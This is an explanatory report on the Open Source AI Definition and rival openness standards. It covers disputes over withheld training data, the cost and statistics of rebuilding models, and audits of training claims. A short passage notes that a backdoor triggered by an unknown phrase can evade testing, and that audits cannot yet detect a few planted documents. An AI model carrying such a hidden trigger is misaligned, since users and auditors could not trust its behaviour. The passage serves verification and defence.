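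The OSI describes the results as a learning exercise and "not certifications of any kind". It reviews licences and other legal terms, as it does for software, but not individual AI systems, partly because its volunteers had trouble finding documents. Developers therefore decide whether to claim the label, and outsiders have to check their claims. Open Future supports the definition in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward*, but argues that it will need a compliance process that covers systems as well as their licences.

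### The dispute over withheld data

The most common objection is that nobody can study data they cannot see. Even a full account of how the society's volunteers labelled their plant photographs would not reveal which foxgloves were mislabelled. A critic of RC1 made this point about bias and data quality on the Open Source Initiative's forum, in an assessment written largely by an OpenAI model. The critic also asked 15 practitioners whether they would rather modify a model through its data or its weights, and 87 per cent chose the data. A poll of 15 people is weak evidence, and the records on Hugging Face suggest the opposite preference.

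The OSI accepts that training data is important for studying a model, but argues that practitioners do not necessarily use the data to modify one, and that a good description still lets them build their own version. They can leave out the private data and retrain on the rest, or replace it with their own. For example, a hospital could use a description of another hospital's records to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

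This reply is stronger for modifying a model than for studying it. A second hospital might well build a useful model this way, but it would learn little about errors in the first hospital's records. It would also need its own patients, which a university researcher or a patients' group does not have. The OSI writes that outsiders would be working from "the same information as the original developers", but outsiders would have only the description of the data, while the developers also have the records.

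The OSI defends the definition mainly by arguing that requiring developers to release all their training data would shrink open source AI to a tiny niche of systems trained only on open data. The website of All Things Open, the conference where the OSI launched the definition, makes a similar argument that under such a rule, open systems would always have to use smaller datasets and nobody could build one on medical records. The OSI wants open developers to be able to train on the same kinds of data as their closed competitors.

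*Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a post on the OSI's forum, answers that hardly anyone is asking for a rule that strict. Its author would prefer openly licensed data but accept data that is merely public, such as the web pages collected by the non-profit archive Common Crawl. The author also expects the niche to grow. Only a small fraction of today's open-source software existed when the original Open Source Definition appeared, and a demanding definition for AI might encourage people to publish more data.

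Both sides accept a model trained on web pages that its developer may not republish, but they disagree about data that people have to buy and data that they cannot get at all. In another post in the forum thread *The Open Source AI Definition v.1.0-RC1 is available for comments*, a commenter rejects both, arguing that a fee discriminates against people who cannot pay and that unshareable data defeats the four freedoms. The OSI compares paid data to a part that someone has to buy for an open hardware design. Karsten Wade, who had reviewed Grok for the OSI, proposed that version 1.0 accept only open and public data. Supporters of this compromise wanted to leave the harder cases until later.

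Wade's rule would have made the label more informative, but it would have denied it to a hospital that published everything except its patients' records. Critics suggested that patients could agree to publication. The OSI answers that patients may be willing to let a hospital train on their records without wanting strangers to read them. That is a good reason to let the hospital publish its model, but it does not settle whether that model should have the same label as one whose data anyone can inspect.

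Several forum participants therefore wanted two names. Sam suggested "Open Source AI Lite", after the Lesser GPL, which makes concessions to proprietary software. Shuji Sado, who has translated the OSI's definitions into Japanese since 1998, thought it unfair for models built on a fully published Japanese dataset to share a label with models whose developers disclose the minimum. The OSI prefers a single threshold. Stefano Maffulli, then its executive director, pointed out in 2025 that Linux and BSD have very different licences and both count as open source. But both licences apply to software whose source code is available to users, while the dispute over AI is about whether users should get a model's source at all.

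Critics outside the forum included the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects; Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK; and Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition. But EleutherAI, the Mozilla Foundation and Bloomberg endorsed version 1.0 of the AI definition at its launch, as did Zacchiroli and Sado. Both men evidently accepted the OSI's minimum while thinking it better to release the data too.

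### Revisions since 2024

The OSI planned for its AI committee to suggest changes every quarter, and in 2025 it said that the definition would evolve. In May 2026 it helped the G7 governments agree on shared terms for AI openness. In June the Open Source Initiative (2026) announced a two-year fellowship with Duke University, whose sponsors include Google. The first fellow, Gabriel Toscano, is to analyse models released since version 1.0 of the definition, including Google's Gemma 4 family, and look for agreement on what the label should mean.

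The Open Source Initiative (OSI) invited researchers, companies and officials to Raleigh on 21 October 2026 for the *Open Source AI Salon*, a day of discussion about the definition's effects and how to apply it. In *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), published in November, the OSI called the meeting the first in a series. It has not announced a new version of the definition, and its website still listed version 1.0 on 1 December, when it published *ATO 2026* (2026), a post about a talk by Toscano.

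The HeadTopics article *Définition OSI de l'IA ouverte* dates version 1.0 of the definition to 2 November 2026, two years too late. It gives the same date for a website whose model counts it quotes, so the writer may have confused the two.

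## Whether a described dataset is enough to rebuild a model

The Open Source AI Definition doesn't require a developer to show that anyone has built a substantially equivalent system from the published information, but someone could test whether the information is sufficient by trying to build one.

Suppose a botanist tries to rebuild the gardening society's model from the society's description of its data, its lists of sources and its code. She downloads the web pages that are still online and buys the magazine archive. The society won't give her its members' letters, so she collects similar letters from another club. She then runs the code on this text, which produces a new file of 100 million weights, and asks both models the same questions.

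If the answers differ, her substitute letters may be the cause. But training usually gives a different model each time, even on identical text. She can judge the description only if she knows how much two models would differ if the society had trained both on the same text.

### Rebuilds and their cost

The best-known early attempt to rebuild a model from a description of its data used Meta's account of its first LLaMA models. Meta's February 2023 paper listed seven sources of text and the share of each, but Meta did not publish the text. In April 2023 the company Together and several partners released RedPajama, a dataset of about 1.2 trillion tokens assembled from that list. They had to guess at some details, such as which snapshots of the web Meta had used. The researchers Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu then trained OpenLLaMA on a trillion of these tokens. Their 7-billion-parameter version roughly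 matched Meta's on standard tests, while Together's own model of about that size scored somewhat lower.

A run of that size takes about 29,000 hours on one chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, if total operations are estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. At $2 an hour, that costs $58,000. So a fairly short description was enough to match average scores at a modest price. But all of Meta's sources were publicly available, so neither attempt tested what happens when a rebuilder has to replace private letters.

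Later projects have often relied on other models. In January 2025 Hugging Face began Open-R1, an attempt to recreate the data and training code that the Chinese company DeepSeek had withheld when it released the weights of its reasoning model R1. Much of the project's training data consisted of solutions that R1 had written. This is a sensible way to make a similar model, but it provides little evidence about whether a description of the data would have been enough, because the rebuilders could use R1's own output.

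Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, avoided this dependence by training a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance, from scratch on public datasets. They ran most of their experiments on a handful of chips. The reranker performed competitively with those that other groups had built on open-weight models. But they only had to match a level of performance at one task, which is much easier than matching a particular general-purpose model.

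Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), shows what a rerun would cost if nothing were missing. AI2 released the training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that the reasoning model with 32 billion parameters took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, also counted the computation that AI2 spent before and around the final runs, for models of two sizes:

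| Work on Olmo 3 | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Who would have to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.49 million | $3.0 million | Anyone rebuilding the whole family |
| Experiments, failed runs and searches for good settings | 6.85 million | $13.7 million | Someone without the final recipe, at least in part |
| Generating synthetic training text | 4.87 million, on a different chip | Not comparable | Someone without the generated text |

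Someone with AI2's full release can skip most of the experiments, but someone with only a description might have to repeat many of them, particularly if it leaves out how much of each source went into the mix. Experiments took 97.5 per cent of the computation in the stage where AI2 chose its mixture of specialised text. The definition's code clause should prevent much of this repetition because it requires developers to disclose the training settings, but it does not require them to disclose synthetic text they generated and kept.

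Outsiders could also run a smaller trial on the 150-billion-token sample of pretraining data that AI2 published for people with less computing power. Scaling down from the figures for the 7-billion-parameter model, we can estimate that a run on the sample would take about 6,000 chip-hours, or $12,000. The resulting model could not match the released one, but if a developer published its own run on such a sample, outsiders could compare their results with the developer's.

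### Why the same data and code give a different model

Before training starts, the code fills the network with random weights and shuffles the training text. A random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, usually controls both. A different seed changes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so training produces different final weights.

Fixing the seed removes these differences but not those that come from the chips' arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. If a chip kept only four digits, 1000 + 0.4 would round to 1000, and so would adding another 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 would round to 1001. A training chip splits long sums among many processors, and the order of addition can depend on the chip, the software version and how many examples it handles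 at once. Each error is tiny, but each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so the errors can build up.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured what seeds do. They retrained five sizes of the Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine times each with the same data, code and settings. With the original runs, this gave ten models of each size. Average accuracy was mostly consistent. To find exceptions, they looked for models more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on any of four tests. (The standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average.) Only two of the 50 runs fell outside, both with 410 million parameters, and both had suffered sudden jumps in error during training.

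Individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the models' answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If each question has four options and the models choose each option equally often, two models with that kappa give the same answer to about 62 per cent of questions. Two runs of the same recipe can therefore score nearly the same while disagreeing on more than a third of the questions. Larger models, which get more answers right, would probably agree more often.

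### A numerical rule for equivalence

These measurements suggest a rule. The rebuilt model should differ from the original by no more than two runs of the original recipe usually differ from each other. If single runs have a standard deviation of *s* on a test, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. Allowing two of those gives:

largest acceptable difference = 2 × √2 × *s* ≈ 2.8*s*

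About 95 per cent of honest reruns would pass on any one test. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) give values of *s* for a larger model in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, changing only the random starting weights. The last column below applies the rule to their results.

| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between runs | Largest acceptable difference |
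|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 70.08 | 0.12 | 0.3 points |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 76.93 | 0.39 | 1.1 points |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.71 | 0.87 | 2.5 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.89 | 1.75 | 4.9 points |

The rule is too strict on some benchmarks and too lenient on others. A rebuilt model that scored 69.5 on HellaSwag would fail, though no user would notice the difference, while one that scored 7 on HumanEval would pass despite losing two-fifths of the original's ability to write working programs. A usable rule must also set in advance how large a difference matters. Getting the uncertainty within a one-point margin on ARC-Challenge would take about six runs of each recipe. Six reruns of the large Olmo 3 model would cost more than $16 million.

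Using many tests also makes it more likely that an honest rerun will be wrongly rejected. Madaan and colleagues used 13. If the results were independent, an honest rerun would fail at least one test nearly half the time. Allowing up to two failures would reduce the chance of wrongly rejecting it to about 2 per cent.

The spread also has to come from the model in question. Madaan and colleagues kept the order of the data fixed, so their figures probably understate the variation between real rebuilds. They generally found less variation between runs than the usual error bar, which reflects the limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), by contrast, reports variation between repeated fine-tuning runs that is roughly twice the usual error. Even unchanged weights can score differently each time, because models often generate text partly at random. *A Sober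 Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, the largest on small mathematics tests. On such tests, the botanist would need to average each model's scores over many attempts before comparing the models.

She could also require the rebuilt model to agree with the original on individual answers about as well as two of the society's own runs agree with each other, for example with a kappa of about 0.5. This would catch a model that reached the same average by being better on roses and worse on poisonous plants. Passing would not prove that her substitute letters were adequate, because the test might not cover anything in them. One failure would not prove that the society's description was inadequate either, because two of the ten Pythia runs at 410 million parameters were outliers even though they used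 exactly the same data.

### Behaviour that tests rarely catch

Suppose the society's model tells someone that foxglove leaves are safe to brew as tea once in every million prompts, and the rebuilt model never does. The chance that 10,000 random prompts all miss this behaviour is:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The two models would look the same on this point 99 times out of 100. The botanist would need about 3 million prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the dangerous answer even once, and roughly 24 million for each model to tell one that gives it once in a million prompts from one that gives it twice. A service that handles 10 million prompts a day would give that answer about ten times a day.

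Testers can improve their odds by asking mostly about foxgloves, but only if they already suspect a problem there. Random prompts are even less useful for finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into a model and triggered by a particular phrase. A tester who doesn't know the phrase may never type it. Rebuilding the model without the documents that taught it the backdoor would remove the backdoor, but the original and the rebuilt model could still match on every ordinary test.

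### Checking a disclosure without a full rerun

A developer can also support its description with evidence about how it trained the original model. The easiest evidence to produce is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely. If the society publishes hashes of its text files when it releases the model, an auditor can later check whether the files it provides are the same ones. But the hashes do not show that the society trained on those files. They can also leak a short, predictable record, such as an address, because someone can hash likely addresses until one matches.

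An auditor can test a developer's description of its training data by starting from one checkpoint, training on the text that the developer claims to have used next, and checking whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) builds on this method. To allow for rounding errors, the auditor divides the distance between the retrained and published checkpoints by the average distance that the two moved from their common starting point. The developer's claim passes if this ratio is small, so the weights need not be identical.

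The auditor would retrain only a few segments, because checking every step would mean repeating the training, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out about a similar scheme. Sampling works well against widespread cheating. Retraining five of 100 segments at random has an 84 per cent chance of catching at least one false segment if the developer has lied about 30 of them, but only a 5 per cent chance if it has lied about one.

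Choi and colleagues add a test that takes less computation because it doesn't require training. A model predicts a piece of text unusually well shortly after training on it, but the effect fades. An auditor can take 1 per cent of the text from each segment and check whether the effect is strongest at the right checkpoint. This exposes invented checkpoints and can reveal that the developer skipped much of the data it claimed to use. To stop a developer from designing a false dataset afterwards, Choi and colleagues also propose computing the random seed from hashes of all the data. Changing any document would then change the order of the data throughout the run, so the checkpoints would no longer match.

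These new tests would add about 1.3 per cent to the computation of the original run. For a run costing $2.75 million, that is about $36,000, plus the cost of retraining any segments the auditor checks that way. Choi and colleagues tried the methods mainly on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. When they secretly added 5 per cent of computer code to one segment, the prediction test did not detect it, because an auditor can test only disclosed text. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining confirmed the difference.

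The methods are better suited to confirming what went into most of pretraining than to ruling out a small, harmful addition. They could still miss a modest addition to only a few segments, and they cannot yet detect a few documents that plant a backdoor. They also do not cover reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, because the data does not exist until the model produces it. AI2 used reinforcement learning in the last stage of Olmo 3's post-training.

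Audits could still help when the data is private. A society whose dataset contains its members' letters could show them to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor could confirm that the description was accurate. This would give the public a reason to trust the description, but it wouldn't let anyone else correct the data. Lin and colleagues use a similar example to distinguish reproducibility from openness. If one organisation shares its data and code privately with another, the second may be able to reproduce the model, but the release is still not open.

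Even when a model can be rebuilt, most users will rely on someone else's account of how it was trained. For one set of experiments, Lin and colleagues started from a checkpoint by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and trusted his published recipe without rerunning it.

### Reproducibility in place of source

Software developers have a stricter way to check that a program matches its source, called a reproducible build. Anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same binary, bit for bit. If someone has tampered with the computer that made the official copy, an independent build will not match that copy. Debian and other projects have worked on reproducible builds for more than a decade.

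Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that AI needs an equivalent of copyleft, the GPL's rule that people who pass on changed versions of a program must do so under the same terms. In Hatta's view, copyleft worked because the source determined the binary, so anyone who received the source had a true account of the program. No single part of an AI release determines the weights in this way. Hatta also argues that copyleft is becoming less effective because AI tools can rewrite protected code with little effort. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a program that identifies text encodings, used an AI agent to rewrite it in about five working days and released the new version under a more permissive licence. Whether this was lawful remains unsettled.

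Hatta's standard would require developers to specify the exact training corpus, every setting, the software and the hardware. Independent organisations would then rebuild the model and publish the results. Where reproducing identical weights is impractical, the developer would declare a "reproducibility budget", which sets the permitted numerical difference and the statistical test for it. The Open Source AI Definition has no such measure of equivalence. Hatta is mainly concerned with future systems that modify themselves, for which the standard would also require a log of changes, but the basic requirements apply to current models.

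Exact repetition is possible but can be slow and expensive. Hatta cites work that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly, and a demonstration by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which a language model gave identical outputs 1,000 times. The second method reduced the model's speed by about 61 per cent, though other engineers later cut that loss to about 34 per cent. Hatta concedes that requiring a full rebuild of a trillion-parameter model would be unrealistic for most organisations at 2026 prices. He would begin with small models and let outsiders rebuild only samples of a large run.

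The proposal is less convincing as a replacement for source availability. Reproducible builds in software start from source that people already have, and Hatta's first requirement is the exact corpus, "not merely descriptive metadata". If the public receives that corpus, his standard is a stricter source rule. If only auditors receive it, they may be able to reproduce an error in the data exactly, such as a mislabelled foxglove, but nobody else can correct it.

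The main advantage of the exact standard is that it covers rare behaviour. Two identical files of weights, run with the same software and settings, will behave the same on every prompt, including rare ones that no test contains. A reproducibility budget can't guarantee this, because weights that are only close may still produce different behaviour on those prompts. The gardening society could plausibly meet the exact standard because its run is so small. For the largest models, outsiders would still have to rely on comparing scores and checking samples of the training run.

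## How the G7, the Free Software Foundation, the Linux Foundation and EU law define openness

The G7, the Free Software Foundation, the Linux Foundation and the European Union have each written an alternative to the Open Source AI Definition. They disagree about which parts of a model a developer must release, when it may withhold the training data, and what it must provide instead. Some of these definitions would let the gardening society keep all its text private, while the strictest would require it to publish its members' letters before calling its model free.

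### Four labels from the G7

Digital ministers of the G7 (2026), seven large industrial democracies, approved a common vocabulary for open AI in Paris on 29 May. The text is called a "Vision" and binds nobody. It treats openness as a spectrum and sets out four labels, from the most open to the least:

- **Open Source AI with Open Data:** the weights, the code to run the model, the training code and all the training data, under an open-source licence
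- **Open Source AI:** the same, except that the developer may withhold data where sharing it is "legally or technically impossible"
- **Open Weights AI:** only the weights and the code to run the model, under an open-source licence
- **Weights Available AI:** the same two parts, under a licence that restricts use, for example by banning commercial use

All four definitions require the developer to release the model free of charge. The G7 uses "Open Weights" only for models with an open-source licence, though people often call any model they can download "open-weight". The society's release qualifies as "Open Weights" because it included a short program that runs the model and a licence that lets anyone use and change it.

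To move up to Open Source AI, the society would have to publish its training code and whatever data it can. That includes the 20,000 questions and answers its volunteers wrote, since no law or technical obstacle prevents their release. It could probably withhold the letters, which privacy law protects, and the magazines, which it has no right to republish. In their place, it would have to provide what the G7 glossary calls "training data information". The glossary describes this in almost the same words as the data clause of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), including the list of data that others can buy.

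The G7's criteria resemble the OSAID partly because the Open Source Initiative (2026) helped draft the G7 text. It worked with the G7 for three months as a "knowledge partner", and its staff joined the negotiations online and in Paris. The initiative says the criteria broadly follow the OSAID, except that they allow developers to withhold data only when sharing is impossible and ask for data information only when data is missing.

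The narrower exception is closer to the OSI's FAQ, which calls for all legally shareable data, than to version 1.0 of the OSAID. The OSI helped the G7 governments adopt this exception, which it never managed to include in its own definition.

The other change makes the G7 text weaker than the OSAID in one respect. The OSAID requires a developer to describe all its training data, including how it selected and filtered the data. Under the G7 text, a developer does not have to describe a dataset it publishes. If the society published its text, readers would have everything the model learned from but might never know that volunteers had removed the pesticide instructions.

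"Impossible" is also less strict than it sounds. The society could make sharing legally impossible by choosing to sign a contract with a publisher that forbids republication when another publisher would have allowed it. Debian's developers had a similar worry about artists who delete a layered file to avoid releasing it. The G7 text does not address such cases. It also does not specify which country's law applies when a dataset is lawful to share in one country but not in another, or mention data that is lawful to share but dangerous.

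Its glossary says that training data information "must should include" the description and the lists. This is apparently an editing error, and it leaves unclear whether they are required or only recommended.

The labels also combine how much a developer releases with what the licence allows, although the two can vary separately. If the society published every file it had but banned commercial use, its model would get the same label, Weights Available AI, as one whose developer published only the weights under that ban. The ministers partly make up for this by asking anyone who calls a model "open" to state which parts are available and with what restrictions. None of the labels requires test results, although the introduction mentions security vulnerabilities and concerns about dual use, where the same model can serve civilian and harmful purposes.

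### Free models and excusable ones

The Free Software Foundation makes no exception for data that a developer cannot share. Under the preliminary position it announced in October 2024, a machine-learning application is free only if its software is free and its training data and the scripts that process the data respect the four freedoms. The foundation's newsletter, *Free Software Supporter* (2024), summarizes the position.

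This rule is demanding because it applies the freedoms to the data itself, so people would have to be able to change and share the training text, not just read it. A web page that anyone can visit but nobody may republish would fail, as would a magazine archive that anyone can buy. The society could meet the rule only by training a new model without the magazines, the letters and most of its web pages, or by getting permission for all of them.

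The Foundation bases this position on users' control over their computing. In *Free Software Foundation’s criteria for free machine learning applications*, the slides for a 2025 talk, Kooyman and Siewicz argue that users should get everything they need to control the computing they do with a model, including the means to retrain it from scratch and to train it further. The argument does not depend on calling training data source code, since they hold that the parts of a model that are not software have no equivalent of source code.

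In the Free Software Foundation's talk *FSF's criteria for free machine learning applications* (2025), the speakers gave bias as their main example. They said that, as far as they knew, further training cannot remove a bias that a model has already learned. They also listed this among their unanswered questions and said at the start that they were not experts in machine learning. Further training may well reduce a bias, so a member's letter would be a stronger example, because only retraining is sure to remove the letter.

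A developer may have good reasons to withhold training data, and the Foundation's 2024 statement gives the example of personal medical data. In the passage reproduced in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a discussion on the OSI's forum, the Foundation would call such an application nonfree as a whole, but says that using it "could be ethically excusable". For example, if a hospital trained a model on its patients' scans and published everything except the scans, the model would not be free, but a doctor might do nothing wrong by using it to find tumours.

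In a reply in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, one commenter took this as a sign that the Foundation and the OSI are close. The commenter argued that the Foundation equates freedom with morality, so a model that is unfree but excusable must fall in a grey area. The two bodies agree that hospitals should not have to publish their patients' records. But the OSAID would let a hospital call its model open source if it described the scans, while the Foundation would not let it call the model free on any terms.

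Because the Free Software Foundation separates the label from the moral judgement, it can accept that a hospital's cancer model is worth having without loosening its definition for every developer with a private dataset. The hospital can still publish the model, but can't call it free. The drawback is that "nonfree" covers both the hospital, which released all it could, and a company that released nothing. The G7's labels would distinguish them.

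The Free Software Foundation hasn't fully worked out when a nonfree system might be morally justifiable. At the talk, an audience member asked about software that detects images of child sexual abuse, which developers may need to train on such images. The speakers replied that they were asking themselves the same question. They said that a nonfree system might be justifiable in some cases, but that a firm rule could also push people to find methods that don't depend on private data, and that exceptions make it too easy to stop looking for those methods.

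They also compared models with unshareable data to what the Foundation used to call the Java trap. Before a free version of the Java platform existed, people wrote Java programs under free licences that could run only on Sun's proprietary software. A model might be in the same position if its developer licensed every file freely but the law prevented the release of its data. Programmers eventually solved the Java problem by writing a free version of the platform. Someone could do the same for a model by collecting data from people who agree to its publication, but no equivalent exists for the abuse images.

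The Foundation has not finalised its criteria. In 2025 Kooyman and Siewicz called them "a work in progress" with no deadline, though they said finishing would not take years. In an April 2026 blog post about licences, the Foundation listed more specifically what users need: the complete training inputs, the training settings, the trained model, and the source code for training, testing and running it.

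### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let people use a model for anything except a list of harmful purposes, such as surveillance or crime prediction. BLOOM, the multilingual model that the OSI's volunteers reviewed, has one of these licences. In its post, the Free Software Foundation calls them nonfree and unethical. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reproduces much of the post.

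The Free Software Foundation's definition has for decades included the freedom to run a program for any purpose, and a ban on surveillance limits that freedom just as a ban on commercial use does. The speakers at the 2025 talk applied the same reasoning to environmental damage. They might personally welcome a limit on it, but they could not call a model with such a limit free.

The post also objects that RAIL licences do not require developers to release the training inputs, settings or code. This is true, but permissive licences such as MIT, which the Foundation accepts as free, do not require it either. The objection is really about marketing, because a developer can use the word "responsible" while withholding everything that would let users control the model.

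On whether the restrictions prevent harm, the Foundation points out that a developer can use such a licence and still exercise power over its users. A licence is unlikely to stop a government that is willing to put AI on armed drones, a risk that one Slashdot reader cited, along with governments' large amounts of data, in defending restrictions. It might deter a company that has lawyers and could lose customers, which is a modest benefit. But every user has to work out what the restrictions forbid. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Red Hat lawyer Richard Fontana warns that unfamiliar, restrictive and unclear drafting creates a legal risk that genuine open-source licences do not.

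### The Linux Foundation's inventory

The Linux Foundation, which hosts Linux and many other projects that companies develop together, takes a more detailed approach. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components of a model release and sorts them into three classes. Each higher class includes everything in the class below it.

| Class | What it adds |
|---|---|
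| III. Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card and, optionally, sample outputs |
| II. Open Tooling | Code for training, validation and testing; code for running the model; evaluation code; evaluation data; supporting libraries and tools |
| I. Open Science | Research paper, training datasets, data preprocessing code, intermediate checkpoints and, optionally, other metadata |

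The list includes documents that the OSAID leaves out. A model card describes the model's intended uses, risks and performance, and a data card summarises what a dataset contains and how the developer collected it. The technical report explains how the model performs and how to use it. For evaluation results, developers must name the version of each standard test they used and publish in full any test they wrote themselves.

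The society would fail Class III because it published the weights without any of these documents. If it added them, it could qualify while keeping all its training text and code private. Class II would also require the questions the society's volunteers used to test the model. Only Class I requires training data.

Class I is more lenient about data licences than the Free Software Foundation is. White and colleagues prefer an open licence, but they accept datasets under any licence, or none, as long as the developer provides them. A link to a public dataset is enough if the developer also releases the preprocessing code. The rule for private data is less clear. White and colleagues require the datasets, then add that developers should document any privacy or sensitivity limits on sharing, but they don't say whether doing so excuses the developer from providing the data. The stricter reading,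 that it does not, fits better because the class exists to let others reproduce the whole model. On that reading, the society's letters would keep the model in Class II.

A release can satisfy the OSAID without qualifying for the framework's lowest class, because the OSAID requires neither evaluation results nor a model card. A Class II release can also fail the OSAID, because it need not include preprocessing code or a complete description of the training data, both of which the OSAID requires. A reader would learn more about how well a model behaves from the Class II release, and more about how to rebuild it from the OSAID's data information.

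The framework is also stricter about the final optimizer state, which helps others resume training. It requires this file whenever the training method produces one, while the OSAID only suggests it.

Every required part except the Class I datasets must have an open licence that suits its type, with an open-source licence for code and usually a data or content licence for the rest. White and colleagues classify BLOOM as "source-available" because of its RAIL licence, regardless of what else its developers published. They take this all-or-nothing rule from open-source software and say that the classes measure completeness, not degrees of openness.

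Developers assess their own models by filling in a web form, the Model Openness Tool, which works out the class and supplies a badge. Anyone can file a dispute if a developer claims too much, but White and colleagues mention no penalty beyond a damaged reputation. An outsider can easily check whether a file exists, but checking whether a data card is accurate is much harder, so the audits of checkpoints and training segments would still be useful.

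### One licence for the whole package

Researchers trying to follow the framework struggled to work out which licence to use for each file. The Linux Foundation responded with OpenMDW, a single licence that covers a model's weights, architecture, code, data and documentation. It published the first version in 2025 and version 1.1 on 28 May 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026), the day before the G7 ministers approved their labels.

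Dolan submitted version 1.1 of the licence to the OSI for approval on 13 August on the foundation's behalf (*For Approval*, 2026). The licence gives people permission under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret law to do anything with the materials they receive. Weights might fall under any of these laws, and ordinary software licences may not cover them all. People who pass on the materials must keep a copy of the licence and any notices of origin with them. The licence does not restrict what the model produces. Dolan says the chip maker Nvidia uses it for 19 models.

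OpenMDW does not require a developer to release any particular materials. The Linux Foundation's *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge* explains that the licence's list of covered materials is not a list of what a release must contain. The society could release its weights under OpenMDW and withhold everything else. Even if the OSI approved the licence, that release would still fail the OSAID. A buyer who sees only the licence's name therefore learns what they may do with the files, but not which files the release includes.

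Under version 1.0, people lost their rights if they sued over patents in the materials. The one substantive change in version 1.1 is that they also lose them if they sue over copyright, unless someone sued them first. This matters more for models than for most software, because many people own copyright in training text. If the magazines' publisher downloaded the society's model and then sued over its articles, it would lose permission to use the model. That may discourage opportunistic suits, but it also puts pressure on authors with a fair complaint.

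The developer also gives no assurance that it had the right to use its data, and users are solely responsible for clearing other people's rights. In a reply under the same title, *For Approval*, the lawyer Pamela Chestek (2026) objected that users could lose their licence, and perhaps their whole business, for failing at an impossible task. Nobody can find every author in trillions of words of text. Because the licence grants permission "subject to your compliance with this agreement", a court might treat clearing rights as a condition of that permission. The drafters may have meant the clause only as a disclaimer, and if so, they could fix the problem by rewording it. The OSI has not yet decided.

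### A stricter register and a graded description

The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed initiative, keeps a register of open software, data and AI systems that serve development goals. Its Digital Public Goods Standard requires an AI system's training data to have an open licence. The hospital that withheld its patients' scans could satisfy the OSAID if it described them fully, but it could not list its AI system in the register. A ministry of health that chooses an AI system from the register can be confident that its staff may inspect and change the training data, though it will have fewer medical models to choose from.

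Mozilla and Columbia University took the opposite approach at the 2024 Columbia Convening on openness in AI, which brought together researchers and developers. The resulting framework sets no minimum. It describes how open each part of a model and the product around it is, including data, code, weights, documentation and safeguards. Readers could see at a glance that the hospital had withheld only its scans, but someone would still have to set a threshold before a procurement officer could decide whether the model is open enough to buy.

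### The exemption in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, attaches legal consequences to openness. It regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

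The society's model is far too small to reach the threshold. Even a week of training on ten chips, at the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip assumed earlier, comes to about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, a fortieth of the threshold. The model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens, took 1.7 × 10²³ operations, which is just over. People who fine-tune a model take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the original computation. Full fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens used 1/400,000 of its original computation.

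A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has four basic duties:

1. to keep technical documentation ready for regulators, including how it trained and tested the model and with what results
2. to give companies that build on the model the information they need
3. to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including ways to respect authors who opt out of data mining
4. to publish a summary of the content it used for training

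The Act waives the first two duties for open-source models. It also exempts their developers from the requirement that developers based outside the EU appoint a representative there. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, change and distribute it. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it. It need not publish its training code or data, so a model can be open source under the Act but only Open Weights AI in the G7's terms.

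Under the guidelines' definition of an open licence, a developer loses the exemption if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, requires companies above a certain number of users to request a separate licence, or charges for access. The ban on charging departs from free-software tradition, in which people may sell copies as long as buyers get the four freedoms. The guidelines are more permissive than the OSI or the Free Software Foundation about restrictions on harmful uses, because they allow narrow, proportionate terms that restrict uses with a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights. A model with a carefully drafted ban on some dangerous use could therefore keep the exemption even if programmers don't consider it open source.

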